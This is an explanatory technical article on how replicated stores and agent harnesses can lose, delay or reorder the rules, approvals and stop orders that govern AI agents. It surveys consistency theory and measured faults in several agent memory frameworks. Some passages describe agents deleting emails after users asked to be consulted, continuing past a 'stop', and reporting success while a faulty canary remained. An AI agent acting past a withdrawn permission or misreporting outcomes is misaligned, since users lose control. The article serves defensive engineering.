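# Consistency guarantees for the safety-relevant state of AI agents

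## Agent state and the guarantees a store can give

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. What the agent may do at a given moment depends on data outside the model, including the operator's instructions, the user's restrictions, approvals, and a spending limit. This data is safety-relevant state if losing, delaying or reordering it can make the agent do something the rules forbid or no longer permit.

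Many stores keep their data in several copies, and the copies can differ for a while. Over some five decades, researchers in distributed computing have worked out which consistency guarantees such a store can give, meaning guarantees about the order and freshness of the data it returns. *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015) catalogues more than fifty, ranging from almost no guarantee to the behaviour of a single machine. Stronger guarantees make a store slower or less available, so people who build agents have to decide which kinds of state justify them.

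### The agent loop

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The text it outputs can depend only on its trained weights and the text it receives, which is called the context window. The software around the model, usually called the harness, has to build the context window anew for every call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt opens with general instructions and a list of available tools. The harness adds a message on permissions, covering which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user before running a command. Standing instructions from the developer and the user follow, then a note on the local environment, and finally the user's request. The model outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the output is a tool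 request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

Many agents also use a memory store, a collection of notes from earlier sessions. Before a call, the harness may therefore gather material from a conversation store, a memory store, configuration files and tool results. Anthropic's API for its Claude models works the same way, and *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with every request. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but this thread is another stored copy, and it expires five minutes after its last request.

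Order matters inside the context window too. When a user changes Codex's approval mode mid-conversation, the harness normally leaves the old permissions message in place and appends a new one, because editing earlier text would throw away cached computation. The window then contains two sets of permissions that may contradict each other, and the later one applies. If their order were reversed, the agent would work under permissions the user had just withdrawn.

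Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps a session's log in durable storage, separate from the harness, so that a new harness can fetch the log and resume after a crash. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes a further distinction in a heading: "The session is not Claude's context window". The harness may select or rearrange events from the log before passing them to the model, and it may replace older parts of the context with a summary (compaction). A rule can therefore be lost between the person who wrote it and the copy of the store that the harness reads, or between the harness and the context window. The guarantees in the rest of this section cover only the first case.

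### The kinds of state and how each fails

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents whose behaviour depends on earlier sessions. It argues that "memory" is too narrow a word for what an agent carries forward, which also includes permissions, credentials, lists of open tasks and commitments to outsiders. For safety, seven kinds of state should be treated separately, because the same fault in the store affects each one differently.

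| Kind of state | If it is missing | If it arrives late | If the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions (the operator's standing rules) | The agent works without the operator's limits | The agent follows last week's rules after the operator has tightened them | An old version replaces the new one |
| User constraints ("ask before deleting") | The agent deletes without asking | The agent asks, but only after the first deletions | The task arrives ahead of its restriction |
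| Approvals and permissions | Without the approval, work stalls; without the revocation, the permission stands | A permission outlives its withdrawal | A grant appears to follow the revocation that ended it |
| Stop orders | The agent runs on | The agent takes further actions before it halts | An earlier "resume" looks newer than "stop" |
| Budgets | Past spending vanishes and the agent spends the money again | Agents that share a budget each see too much left | An old balance overwrites a newer one |
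| Memories | A warning from an earlier session ("this folder is the only copy") is gone | The agent relies on a fact that the user has already corrected | The old fact looks like the correction |
| Conversation history | The agent has a "yes" without the question | The agent repeats an action because its result has not appeared | A "yes" attaches to the wrong question |

Losing a revocation is worse than losing an approval. A lost approval only delays the agent, which has to ask again, but a lost revocation leaves a withdrawn permission in force, and nothing in the agent's context shows that the revocation is missing. Ding and colleagues give the examples of a cached credential that grants access long after the user meant it to lapse, and a months-old summary that prevails over fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval. Filtering the current prompt fixes neither fault, because both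 are in stored data. Among the 435 works they coded, more research addresses accumulating and retrieving state than governing it or recovering from errors in it.

### Two failures in one conversation

Stores keep copies of data, called replicas, so that the data survives a crash or sits closer to its readers. A new message reaches one replica first, then spreads to the others.

A user at a laptop writes "ask before deleting". After the store confirms the message, the user writes "clean up my inbox". The two messages travel separately to a second replica, where "clean up my inbox" arrives first. The agent reads from that replica, finds a request with no restriction, and starts deleting emails. Later, when both messages have reached every replica, the user sends "stop" from a phone. The store confirms this message too, but the agent then reads from a replica that "stop" has not yet reached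 and keeps deleting emails.

To judge such a history precisely, Viotti and Vukolić use a notation that they take from the computer scientist Sebastian Burckhardt. Call the three messages w1, w2 and w3, and the agent's two reads r1 and r2. Four relations between operations do most of the work:

- rb, returns-before: a is before b in rb if a finished before b began, in real time.
- so, session order: the same relation, restricted to operations of one client. The laptop, the phone and the agent are three clients here, so they have three sessions.
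- vis, visibility: a is visible to b if the effects of a had reached the place where b ran.
- ar, arbitration: a single order over all operations, by which the store settles conflicts between writes that did not see each other.

In the first failure, r1 reflects w2 but not w1, even though w1 precedes w2 in so. In the second, r2 does not reflect w3, even though w3 precedes r2 in rb. A guarantee rules out a failure if no choice of vis and ar satisfies the guarantee and also matches what the reads returned.

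### Agreement in the end

Under eventual consistency, replicas agree at some time after writes stop. The formal definition requires that, for any write and any session, only finitely many later operations in that session miss the write. Each read must also return the result determined by the writes visible to it, and the causal order must contain no cycles. Both inbox failures satisfy this definition, since each involves one read that missed one message. Eventual consistency is little help with a stop order because the definition would still be satisfied if ten thousand reads missed the order.

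A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) also guarantees that replicas which accept writes independently will reach the same value once they have received the same updates. Viotti and Vukolić call this property strong eventual consistency and formalize it as a requirement that two reads that see the same set of writes return the same value. The simplest example is a set that only grows. Its replicas merge by taking the union of what they hold, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which the pieces arrive or how often they are repeated. Two CRDT replicas that have received both "may delete" and "may not delete" must therefore resolve the conflict the same way. But a replica that has received only "clean up my inbox" can correctly return only that instruction, so a CRDT permits both failures.

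### Promises to one client

Session guarantees concern what a single client observes, even if it moves from one replica to another. Douglas Terry and colleagues introduced four of them in 1994. XDN's *Consistency Models*, the documentation of a system that lets developers choose a guarantee for a replicated service, states them in terms of D(r), the set of writes that a replica has applied when it serves the read r:

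- Read your writes: D(r) contains every write that the client issued before r.
- Monotonic reads: if the client reads r and later r′, then D(r) is a subset of D(r′), so nothing the client has seen disappears again.
- Monotonic writes: every replica applies the client's writes in the order in which the client issued them.
- Writes follow reads: if the client reads r and then writes w, every replica applies the writes in D(r) before it applies w.

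Read your writes ensures that the user sees both messages on reopening the conversation on the laptop, but it does nothing for the agent, which is another client. Monotonic reads would keep the restriction in the agent's view once the agent had read it, but the agent had not read it. Monotonic writes does prevent the first failure, because both messages came from the laptop's session and no replica may apply the second without the first. Terry's original definition imposes this rule, and Viotti and Vukolić describe it the same way in their prose, but their formula constrains only ar, the order for settling conflicts, so a replica that shows the second write without the first can satisfy it.

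This protection applies only within a session. If the user had typed the restriction on the laptop and the request on the phone, monotonic writes would not guarantee their order. Writes follow reads would, if the phone had loaded the restriction before the user typed the request. None of the four guarantees prevents the second failure, because the agent had neither written "stop" nor read it before.

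### Cause before effect

Causal consistency extends the idea to all clients, so a client that sees a write also sees every write it could have depended on. Its formal definition uses the happens-before relation, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978. One operation happens before another if it came earlier in the same session, if its effects were visible to the other, or if a chain of such steps connects them. In symbols, hb = (so ∪ vis)⁺, where the plus sign stands for chains of any length. A store is causally consistent if hb ⊆ vis and hb ⊆ ar, and if each read returns the value determined by the writes visible to it. Operations that no chain connects are concurrent, and different replicas may apply them in different orders.

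The first failure cannot occur in such a store. The restriction w1 comes before the request w2 in the laptop's session, and w2 is visible to the agent's read r1, so w1 happens before r1 and must also be visible to it. A replica that has only w2 must hold it back until w1 arrives or fetch w1 from elsewhere.

The second failure remains possible. The phone's write w3 and the agent's read r2 belong to different sessions, and r2 reflects nothing that came after w3, so no happens-before chain connects them. This is true even though the store had confirmed "stop" before the agent began to read, because happens-before does not depend on clock time. The definition also does not require "stop" ever to reach the agent's replica. XDN treats the eventual spread of writes as a separate property, which a causally consistent store may or may not have.

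Happens-before records only dependencies that pass through the store. If the user types the restriction on the laptop and then types the request on a phone that has never loaded the conversation, the store has no record that the request depends on the restriction. It may then treat the two messages as concurrent, and the agent may see the request without the restriction.

### One order for everyone

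Sequential consistency, which Lamport defined in 1979, puts all operations into one order that every replica follows and that keeps each client's operations in sequence. Formally, vis and ar coincide for completed operations, and both contain so. This rules out the first failure, because w1 precedes w2 in the common order and r1 comes after w2, which it sees, so r1 also sees w1. It allows the second failure, because the common order need not match real time across clients. The order can place the agent's read before a "stop" that had already finished, so the agent reads an old state without the "stop".

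Linearizability closes this gap by making the order of operations respect real time. Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing, who defined it in 1990, required each operation to appear to happen at one instant between its start and its end. In Burckhardt's terms, the common order must contain returns-before, rb ⊆ ar. The write of "stop" finished before the agent's read began, so the write comes first in the order and the read has to return "stop". Linearizability also rules out the first failure, by the same argument as for sequential consistency.

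It guarantees nothing beyond that. If the agent's read overlaps with the write of "stop", the store may return either the old state or "stop". The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the read. If the agent reads just before the write and then takes a minute to produce its next action, it will act on the old state even though the store worked correctly.

Linearizability is also limited in scope because it concerns single objects. Jepsen, a project that tests distributed databases, points out that an object may be one key in one system and several tables in another. Suppose restrictions are stored in a settings record and requests in a conversation record. The agent reads the settings and finds no restriction. The user then saves a restriction and sends the request. The agent reads the conversation and finds the request. Every operation here is linearizable, but the first failure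 happens again because the agent sees the request without the restriction. If the agent had read the two records in the opposite order, it would have found the restriction. Viotti and Vukolić note that linearizable objects remain linearizable in combination, but this does not prevent the failure, since the agent still performs two reads with a gap between them.

### Groups of operations

Shared budgets have a similar problem. If two agents each read a balance of $100, spend $80, and write back $20, they have spent $160, but the record shows $20 left. This is called a lost update, because one write silently replaced another after its writer had read an older value. It can happen even when each read and each write is linearizable, so protecting the budget requires a guarantee that covers an agent's read and write together.

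Serializability is such a guarantee. It requires that transactions, which are groups of operations on one or more objects, produce the same result as if they had run one at a time. If each agent's read and write form one transaction, one of the two transactions has to behave as if it ran second. That agent would read a balance of 20 and could not spend 80.

Serializability alone prevents neither inbox failure. It requires transactions to behave as if they ran in some order, but Jepsen's *Serializability* explains that this order need not respect real time, or even the sequence in which one client issued its transactions. The store may therefore behave as if the request came first, the agent's read next and the restriction last. It may also place the agent's second read before "stop". In the extreme, a serializable database could answer every read with its empty initial state, as though all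 reads had run before any write, although Jepsen adds that most implementations do not seem to use this freedom. Strict serializability removes it by requiring the order of transactions to match real time. An agent that reads settings and conversation in one strictly serializable transaction avoids both failures, even if the restriction and the request are in separate records.

### The CAP theorem

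No linearizable store can answer every request correctly during a network partition, a break that cuts some servers off from others. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a distributed service cannot combine consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Gilbert and Lynch proved this for linearizable storage in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and the result is known by the three properties' initials as the CAP theorem. For the proof, suppose the servers are split into two groups and every message between them is lost. A client writes a new value to the first group, and the write completes because the service must answer every request. Another client then reads from the second group. Those servers have received exactly what they would have received had there been no write, so they return the old value, which linearizability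 forbids. If a partition separates the phone from the agent, the store can leave a request unanswered, in which case the agent has to stop or carry on without a current answer. Otherwise, the store can answer with the data it has, which may not include "stop".

Weaker guarantees partly avoid the dilemma. Viotti and Vukolić report a proof that, for one class of stores that always answer, the strongest attainable model is a variant of causal consistency. Different parts of a system can also make different trade-offs. In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, written ten years after their proof of the theorem, Gilbert and Lynch described designs that keep consistency high where the application requires it while the rest of the service keeps responding. An agent platform could likewise give a stop order and a note about the user's favourite font different guarantees.

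### Definitions for agents

All of these definitions predate language-model agents, and there is some debate about whether they fit. In a March 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues wrote that consistency for the memory of several cooperating agents "has not been formally defined". They also found no framework for detecting or classifying violations. They divide the problem into two parts: when and in what order an agent's writes become visible to the others, and how an agent should reconcile stale or conflicting records when it reads them.

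Existing theory handles visibility and order well, as the inbox example suggests, but its methods for reconciling records are harder to apply to agents. Yu and colleagues observe that agents keep different kinds of records, such as plans, evidence and logs of tool use, and rarely declare which records depend on which. Records also often conflict in meaning. A store can perfectly order the messages "Archive everything from March" and "keep the tax emails", but they still conflict if the tax emails arrived in March.

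Within months, Khan (2026) formalised part of the problem in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. The paper models an agent's operation as a read, a long phase of generation and a write. It defines five levels of protection, with computer-checked proofs that each level prevents an anomaly the level below it allows. The four anomalies that separate the levels all arise within a single store. A fifth requires replicas, and Khan covers it in a separate proof outside the five levels. Khan presents the work as an adaptation of classical database theory rather than a new theory of consistency.

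## How current agent stores lose or reorder state

Documentation for agent stores rarely uses formal consistency terms. It describes what each operation does, and developers have to work out which guarantees this implies. In 2026 researchers reproduced faults in some of these systems and measured others under load, but public reports of actual harm are much rarer.

### Overwritten memory

Letta is a platform for agents with long-term memory. Its agents keep notes in memory blocks, pieces of text that the harness copies into the context window before each call, and several agents can share a block. A table in Letta's *Shared memory* lists three operations for changing a block and rates how safe each one is when agents write at the same time:

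- `memory_insert` adds text. The table rates it as safe, because it only appends.
- `memory_replace` swaps one passage for another. It is "mostly" safe, because it fails if the passage has changed in the meantime.
- `memory_rethink` rewrites the whole block. It is unsafe, because the last writer wins.

As documented, insertion resembles the set that only grows, since no addition is lost, although the table does not specify the order of two simultaneous additions. Replacement is a compare-and-set, a write that succeeds only if the old value is still in place. This prevents lost updates to the replaced passage, but the check does not cover the rest of the block. If another agent has added "ask before deleting" at the bottom, an agent that never saw the new line can still change the plan at the top. Rewriting has no protection against lost updates. If an agent reads a block and spends half a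 minute condensing it, its new version erases any restriction a user added in the meantime.

Letta advises developers to let one agent make the heavy edits while the others append. For policies, a developer can make a block read-only so that agents' memory tools cannot change it. The application can still update the block through `blocks.update`, but this call replaces the entire text, so two administrators editing a policy at the same time can erase each other's changes.

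Khan tested the shared blocks on a self-hosted Letta server. Four agents had to read a shared plan and append their next step at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error, as would be expected if only one addition survived each round. This result is hard to reconcile with the "safe" rating for appending. A model asked to append can instead rewrite the whole block, which would explain the losses, but so would a flaw in the insert operation.

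Overwriting is also the default in LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain. A LangGraph agent is a graph of nodes, such as model calls or ordinary functions, that read and write a shared state of named keys. The nodes run in steps, and those in the same step can run in parallel. A value that a node returns for a key replaces the old one, but if two nodes return values for the same key in one step, the run stops with an error. LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* explains that this happens because LangGraph has no way to determine how to combine the values. A developer can avoid the error by giving the key a reducer, a function that merges values, for instance by joining two lists.

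The error protects state from simultaneous writes by stopping the agent, but it does not cover writes in successive steps. Khan searched GitHub for the error's wording and found it in issues or pull requests in 34 repositories outside LangChain's own. This is a lower bound on the number of projects that have had conflicting writes, because a silent overwrite produces no message to search for.

### The deer-flow to-do list

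One silent overwrite reached users of deer-flow, an agent application that ByteDance builds on LangGraph. In May 2026 a user reported that the agent's to-do list was visible during a run but vanished when the run finished. Khan traces the fault through the project's own regression test:

1. One node writes the tasks to the key `todos`, and the interface displays them.
2. A node in a later step returns an update in which `todos` has the empty value `None`.
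3. The key has no reducer, so `None` replaces the list. Only one node wrote to the key in this step, so LangGraph raises no error.
4. The run ends, and the saved state contains no tasks.

*Thread state*, a documentation page for deer-flow, describes a merge function that the developers had used to protect a neighbouring key, the list of output files. The `todos` key had no merge function and held either a list or nothing.

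Khan reproduced the loss on an unmodified copy of LangGraph, with fixed nodes in place of a language model. Two tasks disappeared unless deer-flow's new reducer was in place. But the reducer conflicted with an add-on from LangChain that also defines `todos`, with an incompatible type, and LangGraph rejected the two definitions. Removing the reducer brought back the original bug. Both issues were still open when Khan wrote in June 2026. Khan proposes a single definition that all components share.

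A store with stronger consistency guarantees would not have prevented the loss of the list. The two nodes ran one after the other, so the result was already serializable, and a single machine executing the same writes in the same order would also end with an empty value. Khan groups the fault with lost updates because accumulated data disappeared, but does not claim that the later node acted on stale data. The reducer changes the meaning of a write from "replace the list" to "merge this into the list". A list of user constraints stored under a key without a reducer could disappear in the same way, and the agent would continue without them.

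### State lost in a crash

LangGraph saves a conversation, which it calls a thread, as a series of checkpoints. A separate store holds memories meant for use across threads. Developers choose among three durability modes for the checkpoints. The effects of a crash depend on the mode and, for one mode, on the programming language. The table combines LangChain's Python documentation with its JavaScript documentation, *Checkpointers*.

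| Mode | When LangGraph saves a checkpoint | What a crash during a run can lose |
|---|---|---|
| exit | When the run ends, fails with an error or pauses for a human | Everything since the run began |
| async | While the next step is running | Recent checkpoints whose writing had not finished |
| sync (Python) | Before the next step starts | Only the step in progress |
| sync (JavaScript) | During the run, waiting for unfinished writes only at the end | Recent checkpoints, as with async |

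A developer who moves an agent from Python to JavaScript can therefore keep the setting `sync` and lose the protection it gave.

After a crash, the resumed run may read an older state than the crashed run had already read, which breaks monotonic reads across the conversation. The effects of the agent's actions remain, so in exit mode an agent that has emailed a client and deleted a folder can resume with no record of either. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a resumed run starts again from the beginning of the node where it stopped, even if every checkpoint is intact. An email sent early in that node goes out twice unless the developer has made sending it safe to repeat or wrapped it in a task, whose result LangGraph saves.

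In JavaScript, a new thread can also lose the user's opening request, including any restriction it contained. This happens in every mode if the process crashes before the first checkpoint reaches storage. The application then cannot tell from the checkpoints that it ever accepted the request. LangChain recommends recording accepted requests in a separate database before starting the run.

### Memories that lag behind the conversation

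Some memory services save a conversation immediately and decide later what to remember from it. In AgentCore Memory, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the application stores each message or reply as a raw event in what AWS's *Memory types* calls short-term memory. A background process then extracts facts, preferences and summaries, and consolidates them with existing long-term records.

There is a delay between the two stages, and *Memory types* sets no upper limit on it. Suppose a customer ends a session by saying "don't phone me any more", then opens a new session before extraction has finished. An agent that searches only long-term memory finds the old preference for phone calls. The agent could avoid this mistake by also loading the earlier session's raw events, which the service allows. This design is weaker than eventual consistency, because a language model decides what to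 extract and may omit or reword the restriction.

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) describes a feature AWS added in June 2026. The labels an application attaches to an event reach the long-term record unchanged, with no model inferring or rewriting them. The service also never merges records whose labels differ, which keeps one customer's data apart from another's. A database engineer would normally take "strictly consistent" to mean linearizability or something close to it, but neither of these guarantees concerns replicas or delay. A label such as "approval required" will be exact once the record exists, but the record can still appear too late for the next session.

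Hindsight, another memory service, has the same gap but reports it to the agent. According to its maker's account, *Staleness-Aware Memory*, raw facts are available at once, while a background process combines them into "observations". A search result shows how many facts are still waiting to be combined. The observations are graded up to date if no facts are waiting, slightly stale if fewer than ten are, and stale if ten or more are. The agent is instructed to check the raw facts when the observations are stale and central to an answer. The grade ignores how important the waiting facts are, so a single waiting revocation makes the observations only slightly stale. The check is also left to the model, so the warning doesn't guarantee that it happens.

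### A measurement of a live service

The delay in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) comes from MemClaw, a production service that provides shared memory for groups of agents. The researchers tested it through its public interface on 30 May 2026. Several of them work for the company behind MemClaw, and they tested no competing service, but they did publish unflattering results. For example, an agent could fetch another group's records by identifier without the required permission, a gap that the operator closed the next day.

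To measure the delay, one agent wrote eight facts while the test program searched for each one repeatedly from the moment the write finished. MemClaw was in its "strong" mode, which fully processes a memory before confirming the write. Every fact appeared in the first search, after a median of 0.83 seconds, about as long as any search took. This fits linearizability, though eight facts under light load cannot establish that the guarantee always holds. Processing each memory before confirming it slows writes. In a busier test, the median write took 1.8 seconds and the slowest one per cent took more than 19 seconds.

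In a larger test, three other agents in the writer's group searched for each of 40 facts and found the right one in 117 of 120 cases. The search returns only the records most similar to the query, and Margalit and colleagues attribute the three misses to similar facts ranking above the right one. An agent that looks up its constraints by similarity search can therefore miss one that the store holds and has delivered everywhere. None of the guarantees in the previous section covers this loss, because they all assume that a read returns the requested data.

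The results of the contradiction test are more worrying for permissions. Margalit and colleagues wrote pairs of conflicting facts, such as two different regions for the same server, to see whether the newer would replace the older. MemClaw rejected 206 of the 400 writes. Before saving a memory, it compares the text with existing memories and rejects near-duplicates, which contradictions often are. For example, "The agent may delete drafts" and "The agent may not delete drafts" differ by one word. In the 90 cases where MemClaw accepted both writes, it always marked the older fact as outdated. However, this check runs after the write and took up to about six seconds, during which a search could return both facts.

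The rejection rate probably overstates the problem for ordinary use, because many of the test sentences were exact duplicates, and Margalit and colleagues could not separate these from genuine corrections. A rejected write also returns an error, so software that checks for errors can retry it. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions before duplicates.

### Reads that mix two versions

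A memory service often assembles one answer from several reads. If an update happens between them, the answer can combine parts of two versions, a fault that database researchers call read skew. The same fault can affect the agent in the previous section that reads the settings first and the conversation later. *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory* (Qiu and Chen, 2026) examines it in Hindsight and in Cognee, a service that spreads its data over three databases.

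By default, Cognee updates a document by writing the new content, withdrawing the old, and then updating the official record of the source. A search during the update can return both "Alice lives in San Francisco" and "Alice lives in Seattle" as current facts from one document. If these were an old and a new permission, the model would have to guess which one applied.

Qiu and Chen sent Cognee about 20 searches a second for 60 seconds, and repeated this ten times for each condition. With three updates spread over the minute, 199 of 12,010 searches returned conflicting versions, or 1.7 per cent. With four updates in quick succession, the figure was 284 of 12,010, or 2.4 per cent. Every one of the twenty runs contained at least one conflict. They then tried three remedies:

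- Searching twice and using the second answer still produced 126 and 166 conflicts. It also overloaded the service, which turned away about a quarter of the searches.
- A lock made each update wait for searches in progress, and made new searches wait for the update. It eliminated the conflicts.
- A version counter let searches and updates overlap. The service discarded any answer whose counter had changed during the search, then tried again. It also eliminated the conflicts.

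When updates came in quick succession, the version counter made updates faster and searches slower than the lock did. The 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95 per cent of operations finish, was 109 milliseconds lower for updates and 290 milliseconds higher for searches.

In a separate experiment, Qiu and Chen made updates fail halfway. When an update failed after Cognee had written the new content but before it had withdrawn the old, all 50 unprotected searches returned a mixture of the two, and the mixture remained until someone repeated the update. With the lock or the version counter, the service failed closed, refusing to answer until a later update succeeded. Repeating the update once repaired all 80 failed runs.

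Hindsight had a narrower fault. It read an observation over one database connection and then the source text behind it over another, so an edit between the two reads could make them disagree. Qiu and Chen timed edits to cause this in ten trials out of ten. Giving all connections the same snapshot, a frozen view of the database at one moment, prevented it in all ten. Under a more natural workload, only one of 2,551 unprotected searches produced a conflict. The rates for Cognee are not incident rates either, because Qiu and Chen used a single changing document on one desktop computer and chose when to update it.

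### Messages that arrive during a run

Users often send a second message while the agent is still working on the first. How the harness handles that message can lose or reorder instructions before any store is involved. LangChain's *Double texting* describes four options in its hosted service: queue the new message (the default), reject it, interrupt the run, or roll the run back. Open-source LangGraph lacks this feature, so developers have to build their own. Chat SDK, a toolkit for chat bots, has different options and drops the new message by default, according to Chat SDK's *Overlapping Messages*, last updated in October 2026.

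| Choice | What happens to the new message | Effect on the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reject or drop | The system discards it and raises an error | The new one is missing |
| Queue | It waits for the current run to finish | The order is right, but the new one is late |
| Debounce (Chat SDK) | It replaces any message still waiting | Earlier ones are missing |
| Interrupt | The run stops, keeps its progress and continues with the new message | The order is right unless older messages are still waiting |
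| Roll back | The run stops, and the new message starts a fresh one | The message that started the first run is missing |
| Concurrent (Chat SDK) | A second run starts alongside the first | There is no fixed order |

Queueing is the usual way to preserve order, but a queued "stop" has no effect until the run it was meant to stop has finished. LangChain's *Enqueue concurrent* describes a queue that runs messages in the order received, which may not be the order in which the user sent them. If "clean up my inbox" overtakes "ask before deleting" on the network, the cleanup runs before the agent processes the instruction to ask.

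Chat SDK's queue can also drop instructions. By default it holds ten messages, discards the oldest when full, and discards any message that has waited longer than 90 seconds. A restriction that a user sends at the start of a two-minute run expires before the run ends. When several messages are waiting, the toolkit hands over only the latest as the message to answer and puts the others in the `context.skipped` field. If the developer's code ignores that field, the agent receives "clean up my inbox" without the "ask before deleting" that came before it. This is the same as the first inbox failure, which monotonic writes would have prevented.

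Rolling back removes the first message along with the progress. Suppose the user writes "clean up my inbox, but ask before deleting" and then adds "start with the newsletters". After a rollback the agent has only the second message, without the instruction to ask before deleting. Rolling back stored state also cannot recall emails that have already gone out. If the run is interrupted instead, a tool call may have started without returning a result. LangChain tells developers to handle or remove such calls, but removing one can hide a deletion that happened.

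Reordering is clearest when a system combines interruption with a queue. In TanStack's chat library, an interrupting message goes ahead of those already waiting, and TanStack's *Message Queue* specifies that these run afterwards. Its example of an interrupting message is "Never mind, do this instead". If "archive everything from March" was already in the queue, the agent carries out the new instruction and then archives everything from March, although the user probably meant to cancel that too.

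A program can also halt a LangGraph run with what LangChain calls a drain request, which takes effect only between steps. A node that is already running finishes, and a node that is retrying a failed operation continues until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. If a single node deletes a thousand emails, a drain request that arrives after the first deletion does not prevent the rest.

### Actions that finish in another order

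Tool calls can also take effect in a different order from the one in which the model requested them. When a model requests several tools in one turn, ToolNode, LangGraph's standard component for running tools, starts them all at once. Each tool takes effect when it finishes, but ToolNode lists the results in the order of the requests, even if the tools finished in a different order.

Khan gave three small models a task with five tools that had to run in sequence, from creating a database to directing live traffic to it. GPT-4o mini requested several tools at once in all 30 trials, and their effects came out of order in 22. In some of those, traffic went to a database that did not yet exist. Llama 3.2 requested several tools at once in three trials, and the effects came out of order in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by always requesting one tool at a time. Making ToolNode run the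 tools one by one removed the fault. The tools were simulations with artificial delays, so the rates are weak evidence about real deployments, but the fault can occur whenever tools requested together run at different speeds.

In all 33 trials with several requests in one turn, the conversation history showed the intended order. If a model requests a backup and then a deletion, but the deletion finishes first, the agent and a human reviewer will still read that the backup came first.

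### The lack of evidence about harm

No public study has established how often such faults occur in production, and Khan notes that finding out would require large-scale monitoring of deployed systems. In 600 records from MAST, a collection of runs by multi-agent systems, Khan found no case of one type of fault, in which an agent's work survives after the system withdraws the output it was based on. But few such cases would be expected there, because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same data.

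Users affected by the deer-flow bug lost a to-do list, but there is no report that the agent then did anything forbidden. In the OpenClaw inbox incident, an agent deleted emails after its user had told it to ask first, but that constraint was lost from the context window rather than from a store. The lack of reported harm from store failures is weak evidence of safety, because an overwritten constraint raises no error and leaves no trace in the final state. An investigator cannot easily tell an agent that never received a rule from one that ignored it, unless the store has kept its earlier versions and the harness has logged what the model received.

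## The case for a single order over all shared state

The simplest way to protect agent state is to make many agents and replicas behave as if one agent at a time were working on a single copy. Operations on single records would be linearizable, and groups of operations would be strictly serializable. Supporters would extend this guarantee to all shared state, including data with no obvious bearing on safety.

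A single order makes rules easier to check. Suppose each agent, running alone, always keeps total spending below $100. If the agents run one after another, total spending is still below $100 at the end. A serializable system gives the same result as such a run, so developers can test each agent by itself. Without serializability, they have to consider how the agents' operations interleave, and two agents with ten operations each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

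A single order also means that nobody has to predict which data will matter. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that few people would have predicted, measured on a live Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers that run software packaged as "images"). A repair agent had to find every service running a faulty image and restore the correct one. A release agent had to prepare a canary, a test copy of one service that would later receive a small share of live traffic. The repair agent listed three services to fix. The release agent then read its service's image, which was still faulty, and built the canary from it. Two seconds later, the repair agent fixed the three services on its list. Its final check showed the new canary, but it judged that the canary was not part of the incident.

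Both agents reported success, but a faulty canary was still due to receive live traffic. Neither serial order produces this result. If the repair agent goes first, the release agent copies a correct image, and if the release agent goes first, the repair agent finds four faulty services. Giving each agent its own objects to write would not have helped, because the two never wrote to the same object. Strong guarantees for permissions and stop orders alone would not have helped either, because the data that mattered was an image name.

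### An agent step as a transaction

In Khan's model, an agent operation reads some stored values and the list of available tools, generates its output, and then commits all its changes to the store at once. A database transaction works similarly but usually finishes in milliseconds, whereas generation takes seconds or minutes. If a whole task counts as one transaction, it can last hours. Agents also read widely, for instance by searching an entire code repository, so there is more data that someone else might change before the operation commits.

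Databases have two classic ways to make transactions serializable. Under two-phase locking, a transaction locks each record before using it and keeps its locks until it has finished. Under optimistic concurrency control, a transaction takes no locks and holds its writes in a private buffer. At the end, the database checks whether another transaction has changed the data it read. If so, the database discards the buffer and restarts the transaction.

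With locks, an agent that has read an approval keeps it locked while the model generates, so a user who wants to withdraw the approval has to wait for the agent to finish. The optimistic method lets the revocation through immediately and makes the agent repeat its work. This is better for revocations, even though repeating the work takes time and money.

### Khan's five anomalies

Khan names five things that can go wrong when operations of this kind overlap. The central one is stale generation. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads "trip date = 14 June" from shared state. While it spends several seconds drafting a reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The booking agent then submits its request for 14 June. The booking contradicts the current state, even though no component has malfunctioned. Khan constructed the example from a published travel-booking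 workflow, not from a real incident.

The formal definition compares times and values. Operation i shows stale generation if a different agent's operation j writes a record c that i has read, the written value differs from the value i read, and

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i.

In the example, i is the booking, j is the change of date and c is the trip date. If c were an approval and j its revocation, the agent would act on a permission the user had already withdrawn.

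In a phantom tool anomaly, an agent plans to use a tool that was available when it read the tool list, but the list changes during generation and the tool is gone by the time the agent commits. Removing a tool is one way to revoke a permission, so the anomaly includes cases where an agent calls "delete" after an administrator has removed that tool.

A causal cascade begins when the system aborts an operation whose output another agent has already used. If the dependent operation stays in force, it rests on a result that no longer exists. Formally, an operation that has not been aborted has an aborted predecessor, where predecessors are all the operations whose output it used directly or indirectly. For example, a completed task can remain after the plan behind it is withdrawn, or a summary can still repeat a withdrawn memory.

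Khan reproduced tool-effect reordering in LangGraph's ToolNode. In this fault, two or more effects of one operation occur in a different order from the one requested.

In a split view, two agents read different values of the same record from different replicas. The second inbox failure makes this possible, because "stop" has reached the phone's replica but not the agent's. Khan proved that if all reads go to one primary copy that only appends new versions, two reads of the same version cannot return different values. A secondary copy that lags can still return an old value.
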